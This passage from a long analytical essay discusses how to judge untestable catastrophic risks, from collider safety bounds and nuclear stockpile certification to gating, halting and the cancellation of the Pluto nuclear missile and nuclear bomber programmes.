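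Kent multiplied these bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to find how many deaths each one would allow on average.

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main estimate | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, less favourable assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
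| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The team that studied the Moon first said that weaker bounds, including one of about 1 in 10,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Kent doubted that the US government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a risk equivalent to 120 deaths was no more acceptable. By the same measure, the higher of the two figures attributed to Compton, three in a million, was equivalent to about 7,000 deaths in 1945.

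The true risk may be far below an upper bound, and Kent accepted that it might well be zero. But if the bound is the only reassurance, decision-makers have to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. The Moon bounds were also weaker than they looked. They allowed for cosmic rays to have created an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime, which would still have left the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. Using the usual 95% standard would make each bound three times higher, as in the rule of three.

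Kent compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it was below one in a million per year. Such accidents would typically have killed fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations lowers it to about one in 10²².

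Álvaro de Rújula, a CERN physicist who worked on the exploding-star estimate, thought it "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the world's population. Others pointed to the benefits of research or argued that a new risk was tolerable if it was smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one.

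Kent's comparison is a persuasive criticism of the claim that the bounds were reassuring, but it is much harder to use as a rule. If Ord and his colleagues are right about how often arguments fail, no safety argument could demonstrate a risk as low as one in 10¹⁵. Kent acknowledged that the policy would need rethinking if nobody could apply it consistently. His more practical recommendation was to agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment and to involve experts with no stake in it.

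### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 but kept its weapons, whose materials change with age. Its laboratories needed another way to judge whether the weapons would still work. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, by Goodwin and Juzaitis, describes quantification of margins and uncertainties, the method that Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore developed and began using in 2001.

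Engineers divide the explosion into stages and work out what each stage needs from the one before. They then compare two quantities:

confidence ratio = margin / uncertainty

The margin is the gap between the expected performance and the minimum that will work. The uncertainty is how far the calculation could be wrong. Suppose the second stage of a weapon needs at least 6 units of energy from the first, and engineers expect it to get 9. The margin is 3. If their prediction could be off by 1.5 units, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. A ratio below 1 means the weapon might fail even if every error stays within the expected range. Engineers can raise the ratio by changing the weapon to widen the margin, or by running experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

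The US National Academies reviewed the method in 2009 and judged it sound and valuable. They also found that some weapons had little room for error. Designers had made the W88 warhead very powerful for its weight, which left its first stage with a small margin even in the best circumstances.

The ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of uncertainty, and much of the evidence for that estimate comes from the old tests. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 of them, so scientists could check whether their computer programs reproduced the results. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* also describes how heavily confidence in the stockpile had depended on designers with experience of testing, and that experience is lost as they retire.

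A new design would be further from the old test results, so its uncertainty would be larger and harder to estimate. When the government proposed a replacement warhead in the 2000s, Congress asked the National Research Council whether the method could make a return to testing less likely. The laboratories also have to keep checking whether calculation is still enough. According to the National Academies, their directors must tell the Secretary of Energy each year whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and whether they think explosive tests need to resume.

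### When an argument is strong enough

A calculation is most trustworthy when it relies on known physics, has a wide safety margin, has passed independent checks and agrees with tests of something very similar, but few calculations meet all four conditions.

| What helps | A strong example | A weak example |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Hot air losing energy as radiation | Fuel melting in SPERT-I, which set off an explosion the models did not predict |
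| A wide margin | A bomb with a millionth of the fuel needed to ignite the air | The first stage of the W88 |
| Independent checks | Several separate reasons why LHC black holes would be harmless | An RHIC safety argument with a gap that went unnoticed for five years |
| A tested relative | An ageing warhead whose design engineers have exploded before | A mirror bacterium |

A wide margin makes many mistakes harmless. Konopinski and his colleagues could have overestimated the fuel required 1,000-fold, and the 1945 bomb would still have been far too small. But a wide margin does not protect against a process that the calculation leaves out, as happened with SPERT-I.

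Independent checks are the best protection against that kind of omission, provided the people doing them are trying to find a fault. Ord and his colleagues suggest having one team estimate the risk and another argue that the danger is real, then having them criticise each other's work over several rounds.

Developers can also test an important assumption early in a programme, while they can still stop. CERN argued that strangelets were unlikely to form because collisions between heavy nuclei behave like a very hot furnace, where a strangelet would be about as likely to appear as an ice cube. Ellis and his colleagues planned to check this assumption with the first thousand such collisions. The check was useful, but those collisions would themselves have carried whatever risk there was, so CERN still had to rely on its other arguments before switching the machine on.

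## Choosing whether to proceed, gate or halt

Tests, containment and calculation usually leave some chance that the worst credible failure will happen. Decision-makers need a rule for judging whether this *residual risk* is acceptable. They could weigh expected losses against benefits, set a fixed limit on the risk, take precautions against the worst outcome, or wait for better information. These approaches can lead to different decisions about the same programme.

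### A design with a 2% chance of a flaw

Suppose engineers believe that a new design has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cause a catastrophe in use. If the flaw is there, a test has an 80% chance of triggering it, and a triggered failure has a probability *c* of escaping containment. The catastrophe can then happen in two ways:

- The failure escapes during the test: 0.02 × 0.8 × c = 0.016c
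- The test misses the flaw, which later causes the catastrophe in use: 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004

The total risk is therefore 0.016c + 0.004. If engineers skip the test, it is 0.02.

| Chance that a triggered failure escapes (c) | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Certain | 2% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 16 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.416% |
| Zero | 0.4% |

If society will accept a total risk of 0.5%, c must be at most 1 in 16. If it will accept only 0.1%, even perfect containment is not enough, because missed flaws alone contribute 0.4%. The test would then have to catch at least 95% of flaws, and more if the containment could fail. With a test that catches 99%, c could be up to about 1 in 25. If engineers cannot devise a good enough test, the programme has to halt.

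A second test might help. If it caught 80% of the flaws that the first one missed, flaws missed by both tests would contribute 0.08%. Containment could then fail at most about once in 96 triggered failures if the total is to stay below 0.1%. But a second test that misses flaws for the same reason as the first would help very little.

The example assumes that a missed flaw always causes the catastrophe, that an escape does as much harm as a failure in use, and that testing a sound design is harmless. It also assumes that engineers repair every flaw they find. Littlewood and Strigini's work on software gives reason to doubt this last assumption. If one repair in ten fails unnoticed, the total risk becomes 0.0144c + 0.0056, which is above the 0.5% limit even with perfect containment. The engineers would then have to retest the repaired design.

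### Expected loss

Decision-makers calculate the expected loss by multiplying the harm of a catastrophe by its probability, then compare this with the benefits. Suppose the system in the example would bring 100 units of benefit and a catastrophe would cause 2,000 units of harm. Using the system untested carries an expected loss of 40 units, leaving a net benefit of 60. Testing it with c at 1 in 16 reduces the expected loss to 10, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 30 units. If a catastrophe would cause more than 20,000 units of harm, the expected loss would exceed the benefit even with the test, and the programme should stop.

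This approach counts the people a technology would save as well as those it might kill. It also shows how much a test or a better barrier is worth.

The main weakness of comparing expected losses is that it requires probabilities, and nobody can measure the probability of an untestable failure. If the chance of a flaw were really 10%, the expected loss with the test would be 50 units instead of 10. The problem is worse when the possible harm is enormous, because a small change in a guessed probability can reverse the decision.

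An average can also be a poor guide to a loss that nobody can recover from. An insurer can absorb one bad year because it expects many good ones, but a society that is destroyed has no later years in which to make up the loss. Comparing only using the system now with never using it also leaves out the option of deciding later, when engineers may know more.

### A fixed limit on risk

Regulators often set a limit above which no benefit can justify a risk. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. In between, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE set out these regions in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations and developed them further in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, according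 to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*.

The consultancy Risktec gives the usual boundaries as one person's chance of being killed in a year:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

HSE says British courts have given little guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means. The main case was about whether a mine's operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the operator must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

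Suppose the system in the example will run for 50 years and a catastrophe would kill everyone living nearby. A total risk of 0.5% then averages 1 in 10,000 a year for each neighbour, which is the maximum for the public. But with c at 1 in 16, the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000, and the neighbours would face all of that risk in the year of the test. To keep that year's risk within the limit, c would have to be at most 1 in 160.

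A fixed limit on each individual's risk protects people from an operator who justifies a large risk to them by promising larger benefits to others. But this limit is the same whether the hazard threatens ten people or ten million, so regulators need a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once.

Risktec says that HSE first chose the 1 in 1,000 limit because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. That is some evidence of what workers will put up with, but not of what strangers should have to accept from a new technology.

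Regulators still have to estimate a probability to compare with a limit. The limit also doesn't depend on whether waiting would help. A programme with a risk of 0.4% would pass a 0.5% limit even if another month of research could reveal a flaw. The requirement to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) may fill this gap, because a month's delay is often a reasonable precaution.

### Precaution

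Advocates of precaution want decision-makers to act against serious dangers before anyone can prove them. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, contains a mild version, under which governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this sensible, but in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) he objects to stronger versions, which would forbid an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Stopping an activity can also cause serious harm, so a strict principle would forbid both continuing and stopping. A gene drive might damage an ecosystem, for example, but without it more people may die of malaria.

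The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to avoid this problem in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by restricting the principle to certain situations. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if:

- they have no reliable probabilities;
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes; and
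- those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's conditions give a clear answer when the worst outcome of stopping is tolerable. They support not making mirror bacteria, since researchers could still make many of the useful mirror molecules without them. They give much less support to stopping work on malaria gene drives, because people who might have been saved would die of malaria.

In the worked example, the answer depends on where the 2% comes from. If one in 50 very similar designs had the flaw, engineers have a usable probability, and Gardiner's first condition is not met. If the figure is a guess, the condition may be met.

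Philosophers disagree about whether this should matter so much. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. On that view, people could reasonably give extra weight to a catastrophe even if they were sure its probability was 2%. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions even in standard environmental cases. It instead proposes a handful of separate precautionary practices drawn from navigation.

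People also have to decide which harms count as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can go back in time. When deciding whether to halt a programme, it is useful to ask whether people could stop the damage from growing and restore most of what they had lost.

Gardiner's conditions can justify stopping, but they don't show when to start again. If nobody is doing research that could supply the missing probabilities, the same argument for stopping will still apply in ten years.

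### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore the wilderness after it is built on. If people expect to learn more about its value, preserving it for now has an additional benefit that economists call quasi-option value, which is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD explains that this value requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility.

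The worked example shows how much difference learning makes. Using the system untested gives a net benefit of 60 units. Suppose that waiting a year reduces that benefit by 5 units and that research during the year might reveal whether the flaw exists.

- If the research succeeds, engineers repair any flaw, and the net benefit is 95.
- If it fails and they go ahead anyway, the net benefit is only 55.

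Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the research has more than a one in eight chance of success (the 5 units lost by delaying divided by the 40 units of expected loss that success could avoid). If the chance is lower, the research doesn't justify the delay, but decision-makers may still have good reason to stop altogether.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption about technologies such as AI. In their model, a new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

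They also find that if the possible damage is large, it can be better to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's power while a short delay gives up little of its long-term benefit.

Under their assumptions, *t* years without a disaster multiply the odds of an eventual one by e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it was going to happen. If the initial chance is 2% and such a disaster would take ten years on average to appear, the chance would fall to about 0.75% after ten years without a disaster and to 0.1% after about 30.

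Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. They think this is reasonable because people can recognise many possible misuses before adoption is widespread. The assumption does not fit a failure that appears only when someone runs the complete system. If a reactor design stays on paper for 30 years, the reactor will have no accidents, but that is no evidence that it would be safe.

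The economist Joshua Gans draws the opposite conclusion for harms that people can discover only through real use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, summarises his argument that society should adopt AI sooner in such cases, both to get the benefits and to find the harms. This makes sense if people can withdraw the technology when something goes wrong, but it is a poor argument for releasing something like a self-propagating gene drive, because people might discover the harm too late to act on it.

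In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together. A regulator caps how far a company may scale up an irreversible technology, and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives from use or with time. The company may know more than the regulator but care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The company can depart from the regulator's preferred path only by going more slowly, and in their model it does so only when the caution also benefits society. But if even the first small step could cause a catastrophe, the right cap might be zero until other evidence arrived.

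Research during a delay also has to be productive enough to make a difference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than a year behind schedule. In the main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the developer used all its computing power for this research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, or just over 17 months in total. The developer has 30 months, so it cannot meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline if the research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

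Gan took the scenario's figures from forecasters' judgements, since nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. In the model, a pause removes the danger of creating a stronger AI model, but not the danger from AI models already in use.

### When to use a gate

A gate is worthwhile if, before taking the irreversible step, the programme can get evidence that could change the decision. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses a simple version, in which a regulator either allows an AI system's release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or withdraw the system. In the model, this approach is better than taxing expected harm when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the regulator cannot observe their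 beliefs. The trials are useful in the model when the uncertainty is large and the developer can still withdraw the system.

These conditions suggest five criteria for a gate:

- **Obtainable evidence.** A test, a research programme or limited use could answer the question within a reasonable time.
- **A safe way to get it.** The risk of gathering the evidence, added to the risk that would remain afterwards, is within the limit.
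- **A safe place to stop.** Nobody has yet taken the step that would make the harm irreversible.
- **A pass mark set in advance.** Reviewers decide what result they will accept before they see the data.
- **A reviewer who can refuse.** Someone other than the programme's managers has the authority to keep the gate closed.

With a limit of 0.5%, the worked example needs a gate before the test and another before use. At the first gate, engineers would have to show that containment fails in no more than 1 in 16 triggered failures. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 48 successful trials in a row.

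The second gate would require a clean test result and evidence that the test catches 80% of flaws. At that catch rate, a clean result reduces the chance of a flaw from 2% to about 0.41%. Engineers could check the catch rate by planting known flaws in copies of the design and counting how many the test reveals, provided the planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. For the stricter 0.1% limit, the test would have to catch about 60 planted flaws in a row for engineers to be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of flaws.

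Decision-makers should apply the limit to the whole programme. If they allow a new 0.5% risk at each of ten gates, the total risk is almost 5%.

### When to halt

There is a strong case for a halt when all of these are true:

1. **The failure is irreversible.** Otherwise people could learn from a failure and recover, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island.
2. **No test path exists or is likely soon.** If researchers have a good chance of finding one, a gate or a pause is enough.
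3. **Calculation cannot put the risk below the limit.** This includes the chance that the calculation itself is wrong.
4. **The benefit can wait, or people can get it another way.** Otherwise, stopping may do more harm than going ahead.

Several programmes discussed earlier meet some of these criteria but not others.

| Programme | Irreversible? | Test path? | Can calculation bound the risk? | Can the benefit wait? | Decision |
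|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | Yes | Partial, from cosmic rays | Probably | Yes | Proceed after independent review |
| Self-propagating gene drive against malaria | Largely | Partial, from drives that die out | No | Not easily | Gate |
| Sulphur in the stratosphere | Partly | Partial | Only in part | Depends on how fast the climate warms | Gate |
| Mirror bacterium | Probably | None without making one | No | Yes, and mirror molecules may provide much of it | Halt |

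People could reasonably dispute some of these entries. Ord and his colleagues were not satisfied with the argument for the collider, and a strict enough limit would have changed its entry from "proceed" to "gate".

The hardest cases meet the first three criteria but not the fourth. Decision-makers have to compare the harm they might cause with the harm they would fail to prevent. They should look for a less dangerous way to get part of the benefit, as gene drive researchers have done with localised drives. If there is none, going ahead may be justified, but it means accepting a risk nobody has been able to measure. A developer's argument that rivals will continue anyway does not remove that risk.

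Whoever orders a halt should also say what would end it, so that researchers have a target. For the worked example with a limit of 0.1%, the condition could be a test that catches 99% of flaws, with containment that fails at most once in 25 triggered failures.

### What stopping can cost: the W47 warhead

Stopping tests can also leave engineers with a danger they know about but cannot fix properly. This happened with the W47, the warhead on the US Navy's Polaris missiles, during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

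When the testing moratorium began, the designers at Lawrence Livermore had not made the W47 warhead inherently "one-point safe", so an accident that set off its conventional explosive at a single point might still cause a nuclear explosion. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) states that the moratorium prevented the tests needed to develop a safer design. The designers added a mechanical safety device instead.

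Other weapons already had such devices, but relying on one added another way for an accident to happen. Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) explains that with an inherently one-point-safe weapon, engineers only had to prevent electrical arming. With a mechanical device, they also had to keep it from operating too early.

The W47's safety device later corroded. In many of the warheads inspectors sampled, it would not fully arm the weapon, so a large and growing share of the warheads would be duds. Failing this way was less dangerous in terms of accidents, but it undermined the missile's purpose. After testing resumed, Livermore replaced the part of the warhead that starts the nuclear explosion with one known to be one-point safe, and ran a nuclear test to certify the new design.

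Miller and his co-authors at Livermore used the W47 to argue against a permanent test ban. J. W. Rosengren had argued in a 1983 report that a ban would make it much harder to keep the stockpile reliable. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a response to Rosengren's defence of that report, argues that the W47 had not been adequately tested before it entered service. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, adds that the laboratories' use of tests to correct problems does not prove that the tests were necessary. Many problems could have been solved without a test, but redesigning the warhead was cheaper or more convenient. Two-thirds of the problems were design errors, which engineers found and fixed within four years of first production. Most involved warheads designed in the late 1950s.

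Fetter's argument is persuasive for old, well-understood weapons but less so for the W47, whose designers had not finished making it safe. Miller and colleagues objected that no weapon is "thoroughly tested", since engineers usually explode fewer than ten of each type. That is a reasonable warning about every warhead, but it does little to justify deploying one with a known safety problem.

The W47's trouble came largely from stopping tests without stopping deployment. Seven new warhead designs entered the US stockpile during the moratorium. In the worked example, a ban on testing that still allowed use would raise the risk from 0.5% to 2%. A government that stops tests of an unfinished design should therefore normally stop its deployment too. If it cannot, it may need to permit a few narrowly limited safety experiments.

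The case of the B28 bomb ended better. Early in the moratorium, analysts found that the bomb might not be one-point safe, and the military sharply restricted its production and delivery. Data from an earlier test let engineers switch to a safer version. Finishing the most important safety tests before a planned stop can therefore make the stop much less disruptive.

The W52, a warhead for an Army missile, shows what can go wrong when designers trust calculation too much. In 1959 two accidents with its conventional explosive killed six people at Los Alamos. The laboratory changed to a safer explosive during the moratorium on nuclear testing and checked the new design with computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. Its scientists were so confident in the design that they did not test the warhead as soon as the moratorium ended. It entered service in April 1962, and when they later tested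 it, it produced only a fraction of the expected yield. They had a working redesign within three months.

A long halt can also erode the skills that engineers need to restart safely. Miller and colleagues thought this might happen in as little as three to five years. Fetter expected the loss to be slower and thought that engineers could maintain established designs without test experience. Both agreed that experience matters for new designs, so a programme that halts should pay people to maintain its records, equipment and expertise.

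### Who bears the risk and who should decide

The people who benefit from a hazardous technology are often not the people it could harm. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* concludes that for major industrial hazards, individuals' judgements must give way to a public decision with the widest possible support. In Britain, Parliament makes that decision with advice from experts and from those who may benefit or be harmed, and the Health and Safety Executive enforces it.

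Leaving the decision to the developer can produce a bad result even if everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose a company would receive all 100 units of benefit in the worked example but bear only a tenth of the damage. It would expect to lose 4 units by using the system untested, and would lose 5 by waiting a year. The company would therefore not wait even if a year's research were certain to reveal the flaw, whereas society should wait if the research has a better than one in eight chance of revealing it.

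Developers may also be more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that they are, and people who doubt a technology are probably less likely to spend years building it. Regulators have a bias towards caution, because the public may blame them for an accident but seldom for a benefit that never arrived. Developers should therefore supply the evidence, but an independent body should judge it against a limit set by elected representatives.

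Decision-makers also need access to experts who disagree. In 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore's director to let the physicist Ray Kidder study whether the stockpile needed nuclear tests. The director agreed but had Miller, who ran the laboratory's defence work, prepare a separate report. Miller's group had the most direct experience of the weapons but also a professional interest in continued testing.

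A programme whose harm could cross borders needs more than national approval. The Marshall Islanders had no effective say over the tests that contaminated their atolls, and a self-propagating gene drive could spread through countries that never agreed to its release. Esvelt and Gemmell require a realistic path to agreement among all the affected nations. The requirement is demanding, but a government that goes ahead without that agreement imposes a permanent risk on people who cannot vote it out of office.

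## What stopped Pluto, the nuclear aircraft and Orion

Between 1961 and 1965 the United States gave up a nuclear-powered bomber, a nuclear cruise missile called Pluto, and Orion, a spaceship that would have been propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. None of them flew on nuclear power. Documents from the time mostly give reasons other than the danger of testing, but later accounts often present the three, and Pluto especially, as machines that nobody dared to test. That would make them precedents for halting a programme because its worst failure cannot be tested safely.

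### Pluto's ground tests

The US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began Project Pluto in January 1957 to build a nuclear-powered missile. It would use a ramjet, a jet engine whose forward motion forces air in at the front, where heat makes the air expand and rush out of the back. A reactor designed at the Livermore laboratory would supply the heat, so the missile could fly for about a day without refuelling. Rockets would boost it to speed, and it would then cross the Soviet Union at three times the speed of sound, as low as 500 feet, dropping hydrogen bombs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964), a nuclear aircraft needed more than 100,000 pounds of shielding to protect its crew. Pluto had no crew and would carry only a few thousand pounds, to protect its payload and electronics.

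Engineers could test the reactor without flying it by blowing hot compressed air through it. They first did this at Jackass Flats, Nevada, on 14 May 1961, with a smaller reactor called Tory II-A. A 2013 fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site says the first run lasted just a few seconds. Hesse and Standefer, in *Proceedings Aerospace Nuclear Safety* (1964), put it at about 200 seconds and 40 megawatts. They worked for Ling-Temco-Vought, the company designing the missile. Tory II-A reached full power three times in autumn 1961.

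The full-size reactor, Tory II-C, needed a much larger facility. *Tory IIC Test Operations* (Barnett, 1965) describes a store made from 25 miles of oil-well casing, which held 1.2 million pounds of compressed air. That was enough for a five-minute run, and the compressors took five days to refill the store. Engineers carried out 82 major tests of the facility before the reactor arrived, and found cracks in the hot-air pipes that delayed them by three months. They then raised the reactor to power in stages. In one low-power run, some control rods dropped into the core unexpectedly and an operator shut the reactor down. The team traced the problem to a faulty pressure switch before going further.

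The full-power run in May 1964 simulated flight at 2.8 times the speed of sound at sea level on a hot day. The fuel reached about 1,420 °C, slightly hotter than planned. The core vibrated by less than two thousandths of an inch, and about 0.2% of the fission products escaped into the exhaust, as the engineers had expected. They found no damage to the parts they could see without taking the reactor apart.

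Barnett dates this run to 20 May and the magazine to 22 May. Barnett's date is the better evidence because he directed the tests. The Nevada fact sheet gives the run's power as 513 megawatts, while other accounts give 461. Barnett's report gives 461 megawatts as 95% of the average power during the steady part of the run, so that average was about 485 megawatts. The origin of the 513 figure is unclear.

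A five-minute run on a test stand could not show how Pluto's engine would behave during a day of flight. A 24-hour run at the same airflow would have needed about 120 times as much air as the test site could store. The stand also did not reproduce the gusts that would shake the missile and its brittle ceramic fuel at low altitude. By 1964, expert witnesses were telling Congress that Pluto could make no more significant progress without flight tests.

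### Where to fly it

In the worst credible test-flight failure, the missile would escape control and crash where people lived. Livermore scientists studied such a crash in *Pluto: Impact of Vehicle on Land*. They assumed that the reactor had run for ten hours at 600 megawatts before the impact set off a runaway reaction, which blew the reactor apart and released 10% of its fission products into the air. The runaway would use less than one gram of uranium, but the reactor would already have used about 250 grams in flight. The crash would therefore release the fission products of about 25 grams, roughly 300 times as much as the Kiwi-TNT test released.

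A ground run was much less dangerous because it was short. Five minutes at 485 megawatts uses less than two grams of uranium. In *Tory II-C hazards of operation*, Livermore judged that even "incredible accidents" on the test stand would be far less hazardous to people off the site than a one-kiloton atmospheric nuclear test. The same reasoning suggests that keeping early flights short could have limited their danger, although short flights would have taught engineers little about endurance.

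The best-known account of the flight-test problem is Herken's *The Flying Crowbar* (1990). Jim Hadley, a Livermore physicist who had worked on Pluto, asked how anyone could convince the public that the missile would not get away and fly low over Las Vegas or Los Angeles. One proposal was to fly it in Nevada on a long tether, which Hadley plainly thought absurd. A more realistic plan was to fly it in figures of eight near Wake Island in the Pacific, then sink it in 20,000 feet of water.

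Hesse and Standefer had presented a detailed plan for an ocean range at a conference in October 1963. The programme would begin by launching missile shells without reactors. On nuclear flights, aircraft would continuously track the missile, which would end its own flight if it lost the radio signal or electrical power. Engineers would plan each route so that debris from a break-up would not fall on land, in shallow water or on a ship.

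Some test flights would have to cross an island, because the guidance system steered by the shape of the ground. The planners would evacuate the island's civilians and put the test staff on ships or in bunkers. They estimated a better than 98% chance of completing 36 passes without a crash on the island, which left a chance of up to about 2% that part of it would need to be isolated or decontaminated.

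The missiles would end their flights in water more than 7,200 feet deep. Hesse and Standefer calculated that one square nautical mile of deep ocean could safely hold more than 2,000 used reactors, because the fuel corroded slowly and deep water took perhaps 300 years to mix with surface water. They concluded that "a nuclear-ramjet missile can be safely flight tested".

They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their plan answers part of Hadley's objection. Engineers could have repeatedly tested the flight-termination systems on missiles without reactors. But nuclear flights alone could not have shown that a runaway missile was very unlikely. At the planners' maximum of 38 flights a year, ten years without a runaway would have put the 95% upper bound on the runaway rate at about one in 130 flights. To be more confident, engineers would have had to show that the separate shutdown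 systems would not all fail together.

The government had not decided who would judge whether that evidence was good enough. James Ramey, an AEC commissioner, told the same conference that there was no formal process for reviewing the safety of nuclear systems in flight. He wanted a competent, independent technical staff to do these reviews, like the one the AEC already had for reactors on the ground.

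### The decision to cancel Pluto

Herken writes that the question of where to flight-test the reactor "drove the last nail into Pluto's coffin". In the Scientific American interview *Russia's New Nukes Are Similar to a Risky Project the U.S. Abandoned*, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, went further, saying that the prospect of testing Pluto had been "too horrific for the Air Force". He cited the Nevada fact sheet's warning that the missile would "deafen, flatten, and irradiate people along its flight path". But the fact sheet describes this as a danger to American allies if the missile were used in a war, and does not mention flight tests.

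Air & Space Forces Magazine described a dispute over Pluto's funding and military need in its issue of 1 July 1964, the day the AEC and the Air Force cancelled the project. The AEC had asked for $8 million for the next fiscal year. In April, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy recommended cutting $1.5 million from that request, which left enough to finish the Tory II-C tests but nothing for a successor. The committee said the government should end the programme if it did not decide within a year to flight-test the reactor. Its members thought it wasteful to keep spending about $20 million a year on a weapon the Pentagon would not commit to building.

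The committee was therefore pressing for the hazardous test, while the Pentagon preferred to continue with cheaper work on the ground. The Pentagon began studying a flight programme that would cost $200 million to $500 million. Pluto had cost a little over $200 million in nearly ten years, so even the cheapest version would have roughly doubled the total.

On 11 June, the House Appropriations Committee cut another $5.5 million from the project and left $1 million to mothball it. The committee said the full-power run had amply demonstrated the reactor, but there was still no military requirement for it and no vehicle to carry it. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could have contested this by stating a requirement, but his department expected its existing ballistic missiles to remain invulnerable far into the future.

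The magazine was sympathetic to Pluto and went to press before the cancellation, so its report cannot rule out private worries about flight safety. Herken's account has the opposite weakness, since he relied on people recalling events from 26 years earlier. But his account is less one-sided than the legend that grew from it. He says that military planners worried about the danger to allies, that ballistic missiles would reach their targets hours sooner, and that each Pluto missile might cost $50 million, compared with the $5 million or less the magazine had expected. Parsch (2003), in *Vought SLAM (Pluto)*, also lists flight testing, ballistic missiles and cost as reasons for the cancellation.

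Pluto probably ended partly because it was difficult to test in flight, which made the next step controversial and expensive, with costs including a remote ocean range and aircraft to track the missile. But there was a plan for flight testing that a government that badly wanted the weapon could have considered. Of the four criteria for a halt, Pluto most clearly met the one about benefits, because the United States already had another way to destroy the same targets.

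### The nuclear bomber

The Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion programme lasted longer and cost more. It grew out of studies that began in 1946, when the Air Force wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days. In 1956 General Electric ran turbojet engines on reactor heat on the ground at a remote site in Idaho. In November 1958 faulty instruments let the power of a later reactor surge, and some of its fuel melted. An accident of that kind was tolerable on the test stand but would not have been in an aircraft over a city.

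The programme also flew a one-megawatt reactor in the bomb bay of a converted bomber, the NB-36H, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025). The bomber made 47 flights totalling 215 hours, and the reactor ran for 89 of those hours. The aircraft's ordinary engines powered it, and engineers used the flights to study radiation and the shielding that would protect a crew.

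These flights could provide little evidence about the crash of a real nuclear bomber. Safety analysts considered an aircraft with a 150-megawatt reactor that flew for 24 hours every two weeks. One such flight would have produced about 40 times as many fission products as all the NB-36H's flights together, even if the NB-36H's small reactor had always run at full power. A crash on take-off would be roughly a tenth as hazardous as one on landing, because many of the fission products from the previous flight would have decayed by then.

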